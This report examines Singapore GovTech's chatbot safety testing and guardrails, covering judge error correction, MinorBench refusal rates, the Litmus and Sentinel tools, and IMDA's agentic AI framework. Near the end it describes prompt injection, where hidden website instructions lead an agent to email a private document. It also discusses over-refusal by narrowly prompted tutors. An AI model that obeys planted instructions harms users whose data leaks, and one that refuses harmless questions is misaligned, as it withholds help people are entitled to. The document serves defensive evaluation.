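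GovTech's current public test, the *Responsible AI Bench*, partly addresses these problems. In the latest run, from August 2026, a language model sorts replies by whether they reject a request, redirect it safely or engage with it. Rejections and safe redirections both count towards the refusal rate, which averages 87% across the models. The test also places models in realistic roles, such as a physics tutor and a careers adviser, but it still doesn't test an agency's finished application.

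A model needs at least 88% on the test to rank in the top third, and a model with 84% or less ranks in the bottom third. The test uses 50 prompts in four settings. Even if that means 200 replies per model, chance alone could move a score of 87% by almost five points either way, enough to put the model in the top or bottom third.

### How the judge's mistakes change the score

Suppose a chatbot gives 80 unsafe replies to 1,600 prompts, so its true safety score is 95%. The judge misses 10% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. It therefore labels 8 unsafe replies as safe and about 30 safe replies as unsafe. The reported score is about 93.6%, and nearly 3 in 10 of the flagged replies are safe.

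Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a general formula for this error. If s is the share of safe replies that the judge labels correctly and u is the share of unsafe replies that it labels correctly, then on average

reported score = (s + u − 1) × true score + (1 − u)

Here s is 0.98 and u is 0.90, so the reported score is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 = 0.936.

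The same judge would give a worse chatbot too high a score. If the true score were 60%, the reported score would be 62.8%, because the judge would have many more unsafe replies to miss. With these error rates, the judge overstates any true score below about 83% and understates any score above it, so good and bad chatbots look more alike than they are.

A team can reverse the formula to correct the score:

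true score = (reported score + u − 1) / (s + u − 1)

To do this, the team needs people to label some of the replies to estimate s and u. If they labelled 100 safe and 100 unsafe replies, the corrected score in this example would still be uncertain by roughly three or four percentage points either way. Most of that uncertainty comes from s because nearly all the replies are safe, so if the team has more replies labelled, most of them should be safe ones.

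Goh and colleagues rightly tell organisations to check their judges against human labels, but they don't report how often their own judge agreed with people. The judge's error rates may also have differed between the two chatbots, which would make their scores hard to compare.

### Testing chatbots for children

MinorBench, the set of 299 questions, shows how a taxonomy depends on its users. Khoo and colleagues presented it at a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. They interviewed two primary school teachers who had used a chatbot in science lessons, and studied two sets of chat logs, of 282 and 26,525 prompts. Students had asked about sex and illegal acts, and had insulted the chatbot. One student had asked whether they were a mistake, as their mother had said.

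The resulting taxonomy has six categories: danger, sexual content, profanities, hateful content, self-harm and substance use. Khoo and colleagues wrote 49 or 50 prompts for each, many of them questions a child might ask without seeing the danger, such as whether a phone can be recharged in a microwave.

They tested six models with four system prompts. The basic prompt described a teaching assistant for children. The second specified maths for 12-year-olds, the third added an instruction not to answer anything irrelevant, and the fourth also asked for safe and age-appropriate replies. The table gives the share of questions each model refused:

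| Model | Basic | Maths tutor | Ignore irrelevant questions | Also be age-appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.3% | 56.2% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | 70.6% | 96.3% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.4% | 31.4% | 92.6% | 71.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.4% | 65.9% | 87.3% | 66.6% |
| o3-mini | 5.4% | 28.8% | 76.6% | 44.1% |
| R1 Distilled | 6.4% | 17.1% | 22.4% | 19.1% |

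All six models refused less often when the prompt also told them to be safe, probably because the instruction led them to answer sensitive questions gently instead of refusing. Khoo and colleagues recorded each reply as either a refusal or "unsafe compliance". They counted referring the child to a professional as a refusal, but a careful, age-appropriate explanation could count as unsafe.

The high scores in the third column are also less impressive than they look. A maths tutor that answers only maths questions will refuse a question about drugs, but it will probably refuse one about volcanoes too, and MinorBench has no harmless questions to test for this. The benchmark is good evidence that system prompts change behaviour, but weaker evidence about which models are safe for children. Newer models have since replaced the six it covers.

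Khoo, Chua and Shong wrote MinorBench, and Foo is not an author. The paper doesn't name the education ministry or the platform that supplied the chat logs. There is therefore no good reason to assume that Foo's team used MinorBench in any tests it ran on the ministry's student chatbot, the Learning Assistant. That chatbot is part of the Student Learning Space, a national platform that the ministry and GovTech launched in 2018, according to GovTech's *Inside Singapore's digital classroom*.

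A separate study, Yeo's *LLM Safety in an Educational Context*, did use conversations with the Learning Assistant. Yeo examined five weeks of logs from real lessons and asked 12 educators to assess 120 conversations. Students often tried to make the chatbot do their work, or used it to avoid the lesson. Some described upsetting events that didn't amount to self-harm but still needed a teacher's attention. A refusal rate can't measure these problems, because they depend on what the student is doing and whether an adult follows up. *CAREBench* (2026), a newer child-safety test, also covers adults who use AI to harm children, which MinorBench does not.

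### How much a score can settle

Goh and colleagues warn that a perfect score doesn't mean zero risk. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, new risks appear and judges make mistakes. Even with a flawless judge, a chatbot that passed all 1,600 prompts could fail on about 19 in every 10,000 similar ones. The pilot also left out long conversations, in which a user can gradually work towards a harmful answer.

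An agency can still launch a chatbot that scores poorly on a safety test. Goh and colleagues point out that the agency can require users to log in or design the interface to discourage misuse. These measures might deter someone who wants to make the chatbot say something offensive, but they would do little to protect an honest user from bad medical advice. An agency should therefore be much less willing to excuse a poor score on medical advice.

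Goh and colleagues set no pass mark, because acceptable risk depends on the application. They suggest using the first results as a baseline and having people review the failures. A baseline shows whether a chatbot is improving, but a very unsafe chatbot could improve a great deal and still be unsafe. The score also doesn't measure usefulness, so teams have to measure that separately.

Testing applications may also shift responsibility for safety away from the companies that build the models. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this and say their tests should complement those run by the model developers. An agency can rewrite its system prompt, add a guardrail or choose another model, but it usually can't repair the model itself.

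## Why a government builds its own safety tools

An agency can test its chatbot and filter its inputs and outputs even if it can't fix the underlying language model. Companies sell both services, but GovTech runs its own under the name AI Guardian, which includes Litmus for testing applications before launch and Sentinel for guardrails after launch.

### How Litmus and Sentinel work

A team connects its application to Litmus and schedules the tests. Litmus sends the application prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, much as Goh and colleagues did in their pilot, and reports the failures. According to GovTech's *Features & Roadmap*, NAIG has approved some of the tests. (NAIG is presumably the National AI Group, the part of the digital ministry that develops AI governance for the public sector.) Developers can also add Litmus to the automated process that checks and releases their code, so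 the tests run again whenever they change the application.

GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* (2026) explains that agencies use the test results to decide which guardrails they need. They can then get these guardrails from Sentinel, which scores the texts an application sends it.

Sentinel's filters mostly check what users type. On the list GovTech had published by September 2025, LionGuard was the only filter already working in Sentinel that checked replies. GovTech still planned to add a filter for leaked system prompts and a direct connection to Cloak, the service that finds personal data. None of these would catch the bad advice about knee surgery.

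In May 2025, GovTech still labelled both services proofs of concept on its product pages, *Litmus* and *Sentinel*. Sentinel has since become easier to adopt. In April 2026, Thian reported in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* that PlatformAI, a shared platform for building government AI applications, offers commercial language models with Sentinel's guardrails built in. GovTech's product pages don't include adoption figures. Khoo writes that the two services put the team's methods into practice for the entire public sector, but doesn't say there how many applications use them.

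### Arguments for building and for buying

GovTech's best argument for building its own safety tools is that a filter trained on the general internet may misjudge words as Singaporeans use them. GovTech adds that each industry has its own acronyms. LionGuard 2 outperforms newer models on Singlish, which supports the argument about local language.

The case for a government building its own safety tools is much stronger for Singlish than for Tamil. Thian reported that LionGuard 2 was slightly behind commercial products in Tamil, and Tasawong and colleagues later found it far behind Qwen3Guard. Companies also have a good reason to serve Tamil speakers, since there are tens of millions outside Singapore, but less reason to serve the few million Singlish speakers in one country. Even for Singlish, the case may weaken as general models improve.

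Foo also argued in the GovTech Decoded interview that some public needs may not be profitable for companies, and said commercial providers "may not be motivated" to make a dataset for testing child safety. This is plausible, since schools buy chatbots rather than test questions. A government could pay a company to make the dataset, but sharing the evidence is harder. The MinorBench team studied students' chat logs, which a ministry might reasonably refuse to give to a supplier.

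GovTech also warns agencies that an outside service receives whatever text they send it, which matters for a chatbot whose users describe their illnesses and debts. But many chatbots already send that text to an outside company's language model, so using the same company's guardrail would add no new recipient. Design can also limit what outside companies keep. GovTech says it built Pair, its assistant for public officers, so that outside cloud providers log no citizen data or sensitive government information. GovInsider reported in *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* that some agencies can run Google's Gemini in data centres with no connection to the public internet.

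GovTech's own tools also depend on models built by others. LionGuard 2 needs OpenAI's embedding model for every check. PromptGuard, Sentinel's filter for prompt injection, also comes from outside GovTech, but it is small enough for an agency to run on its own machines. Running an open model this way falls between building and buying, because someone else has paid for the research and the text stays within government.

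It also weakens GovTech's argument that suppliers may change their models. That risk is a good reason to have a separate guardrail, but GovTech could download one instead of building it, and a downloaded model stays the same until the agency replaces it. LionGuard 2 relies on an embedding model from OpenAI. If OpenAI withdrew that model, GovTech would have to retrain LionGuard 2, because the classifier's weights work only with its embeddings.

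Finally, GovTech argues that a shared service saves each agency time and money, though a joint contract with a supplier could save much of the same work. With either arrangement, a filter's mistakes affect every agency that uses it. If LionGuard misses a new slur, for example, every chatbot that relies on it alone will miss the slur too.

The main drawback of building safety tools in-house is upkeep, because slang changes and attackers find new tricks. GovTech has released LionGuard 2 and 2.1 since the original in 2024. A large supplier can spread such costs over many customers and probably has a bigger research budget. GovTech has about 3,900 staff, up from 1,800 in 2016, according to Migrant Times' *Singapore Builds Secure AI System for 150,000 Public Officers* (2026). But they support more than 50 agencies, and one of GovTech's own cybersecurity engineers describes its manpower as limited.

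Building its own tools also gives GovTech a conflict of interest, because it makes the guardrails, runs the tests and works for the government whose chatbots it is testing. Outsiders can't check how strict the tests were because the pilot scores are unpublished. A supplier that tests its own product has the same conflict, so an agency that buys its tools needs independent testers too.

Singapore has some independent testing. Thian describes a bulk tender through which agencies hire private testers, and a programme that invites hackers to look for vulnerabilities and has found over 1,000 since 2018. Both seem to focus on security flaws rather than bad advice or bias. The Global AI Assurance Pilot was better suited to chatbots. According to PR Newswire, it paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI, including some in the public sector. The AI Verify Foundation,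 which ran the pilot with a government regulator, has invited testing firms to join a follow-up scheme. Agencies could make good use of such testers by publishing the test results.

### The off-topic filter as a test case

Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety can both block chosen topics, but the customer has to define the topics or supply examples. This suits a bank that wants its chatbot to avoid investment advice, but not a team building a chatbot on healthcare financing, which would have to block everything outside that subject, from recipes to computer code. Before launch, the team also has no real messages to use as examples.

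Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, avoided both problems by generating the data. They had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them on topic and half off. The messages included very short ones, long ones and some in other languages. Chua and colleagues used part of this data to train small classifiers that judge whether a message fits a system prompt.

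They built two versions. The cross-encoder reads the system prompt and the message together, which usually makes it more accurate on short texts. The bi-encoder turns each into numbers separately before comparing them, and can handle longer prompts. They tested both on 17,201 pairs kept out of the training data:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovTech's cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
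| GovTech's bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o Mini as a classifier | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to refuse | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Similarity between embeddings | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The cross-encoder beat GPT-4o Mini by only 0.02 in F1, but the difference in precision matters more. If half the test messages were on topic, the cross-encoder wrongly flagged about 1% of the on-topic messages and GPT-4o Mini about 5%, or roughly 100 false alarms instead of 520 for every 10,000 valid questions. The cross-encoder takes about 0.03 seconds per check on a graphics chip, so users would hardly notice the delay.

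GPT-4o wrote both the training data and these test messages, which probably made the test easier. The cross-encoder still scored an F1 of 0.96 on messages written by Llama 3.1, so it had learned more than GPT-4o's style. Real users may write differently from either model.

Chua and colleagues also report that the filter catches harmful requests, but one of their tests is hard to interpret. They paired harmful and harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with random system prompts, and apparently counted only the harmful ones as correct to flag. But a harmless request about gardening is also off topic for a tax chatbot, so a perfect off-topic filter would flag nearly everything and score poorly on precision. The bi-encoder's precision of 0.84 suggests that it was responding partly to harmful wording and not only to the topic.

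In other tests, the bi-encoder caught 99% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench but only 86% of those in a Singaporean set from the LionGuard research. So GovTech's own filter also seems to have trouble with local language, which is unsurprising because Chua and colleagues worked mainly in English.

They didn't test Amazon's or Microsoft's product, so an agency can't tell from their results whether the filter is better than one it could buy. Building it was still reasonable. Chan worked on it as an intern, the training required no citizen data, and GovTech has used the filter since September 2024. The case for building a similar filter today is weaker, because GPT-4o Mini dates from July 2024 and a newer small model might match the filter without special training.

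### What is binding and what is voluntary

Public agencies must follow IM8, the government's core policy on its own technology. Thian reports that GovTech has revised it to match controls to each system's risk and give agencies more freedom over their security plans. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) has also issued circulars on how the government uses, develops and deploys language models. These are probably binding, since they are ministry instructions. GovTech's *Responsible AI Playbook* refers developers to them but doesn't give their terms.

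The playbook is advice. GovTech has also released a standard for AI agents, but Thian describes it as guidance on common threats and good security practice.

GovTech presents Litmus and Sentinel as tools that agencies can use, and its public descriptions don't mention a general requirement to pass a Litmus test before launch. But teams that get their language model through PlatformAI also get Sentinel's guardrails. This default may protect more chatbots than a recommendation that busy teams can overlook.

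The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator that also promotes the digital economy, writes voluntary guidance for organisations in general. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) covers five risks:

- hallucination and inaccuracy
- bias in decision making
- undesirable content
- data leakage
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which try to override an application's safeguards

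This list is broader than Goh and colleagues' taxonomy, which didn't cover biased decisions or false answers in general. This list doesn't include specialised advice or political content, but an agency could test for both as undesirable content, which includes anything that breaks an organisation's policies.

IMDA advises organisations to set their own pass marks before testing. This makes a poor score harder to excuse than using the first results as a baseline would. IMDA also recommends testing parts of an application separately, such as its filters and system prompt, particularly when the overall results are disappointing. These tests can show which part failed.

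GovTech's experts advised IMDA on the kit. IMDA also suggests GovTech's test set, RabakBench, as one of two options for testing Singaporean content until IMDA's own test set is ready. Private companies may therefore rely on GovTech's work too, which makes independent checks of it more valuable.

### When AI acts as well as answers

A user may notice a chatbot's wrong answer and ignore it, but an AI agent may delete a file or make a payment before anyone can check. A moderation classifier is little help because an instruction to delete last year's records may contain no offensive language. Longer tasks are also more likely to contain a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 67% of the time.

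In their paper on agents, Khoo, Foo and colleagues organise risks by what an agent can do, such as run code or search the internet. Listing risks for each software tool would be impractical because there are so many tools and they change quickly. Capabilities change less, and people without technical training can understand them.

Their Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework starts with a shared register of risks. A team looks up the risks that come with its agent's capabilities, components (such as the language model and memory) and design (such as access controls). It rates the impact and likelihood of each risk on a five-point scale, drops risks below the organisation's thresholds and applies controls to the rest. Teams must apply the most basic controls, can adapt the standard ones and are advised to use the strictest for high-risk systems.

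Khoo and colleagues work through two imaginary agents:

| Agent | What it does | Risks in the register | Risks above the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Searches the web and writes reports | 38 | 10 |
| Vibe Coder | Writes web applications and puts them on a test server | 48 | 25 |

Vibe Coder has only 10 more risks in the register but 15 more above the thresholds, partly because the company in that example accepts less risk. Two organisations could therefore use the same framework on the same agent and end up with very different safeguards.

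One risk for the Researcher agent is that a malicious website could contain hidden instructions. Khoo and colleagues rate this risk 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. They recommend adding a guardrail against prompt injection, cleaning web content before it enters the prompt, and using a structured search service instead of copying whole pages. If the guardrail misses a new kind of attack, the other controls may still help.

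The thresholds have a serious weakness. Both imaginary companies require a likelihood of at least 3 or 4, so they would drop a catastrophic but very rare risk that scored 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood. An organisation could avoid this by keeping every risk with the highest impact rating, however unlikely it seems.

Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that combinations of capabilities are another problem. An agent that reads websites and sends emails could follow a hidden instruction to email a private document to a stranger. A team that considers web access and email separately might miss this. Khoo and colleagues also leave methods for validating the register's risks and controls to future work.

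IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) draws on ARC for its description of an agent's components. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, make people accountable for it, apply technical controls and prepare its users. IMDA considers it impractical for people to oversee every step at scale, so it recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

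Human approval can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much, often because it has worked well before. An officer who has approved 500 correct actions may hardly look at the next one. IMDA therefore recommends regular audits of human oversight. GovTech promises that people will keep oversight of all AI-assisted decisions affecting citizens, but an officer who approves everything provides very little oversight.

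IMDA revised the framework on 20 May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version adds advice and case studies on automation bias, groups of agents that work together, and agents from other companies. Apolitical reports that the update draws on responses from more than 60 organisations and includes more than 10 real deployments. In January, IMDA was already developing separate guidance on testing agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

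GovTech is also developing a registry of AI agents for Singapore's 150,000 public officers, The Star reported in June in *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). It will track who owns each agent and what it does. The registry is part of AI Assistant Desk, a set of tools meant to give every officer a secure digital assistant. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* (2026) reported that some officers were testing the tools ahead of a wider release later in the year. These details come from press reports quoting GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, not from a published specification.

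AI Assistant Desk also prevents agents from deleting files or emailing unauthorised recipients, according to Migrant Times. These limits can stop a harmful action, while the registry can help investigators find out whose agent was responsible. The registry could also help GovTech find agents whose owners have changed jobs. But it can do this only for registered agents, so GovTech would also need to keep unregistered ones out of government systems.
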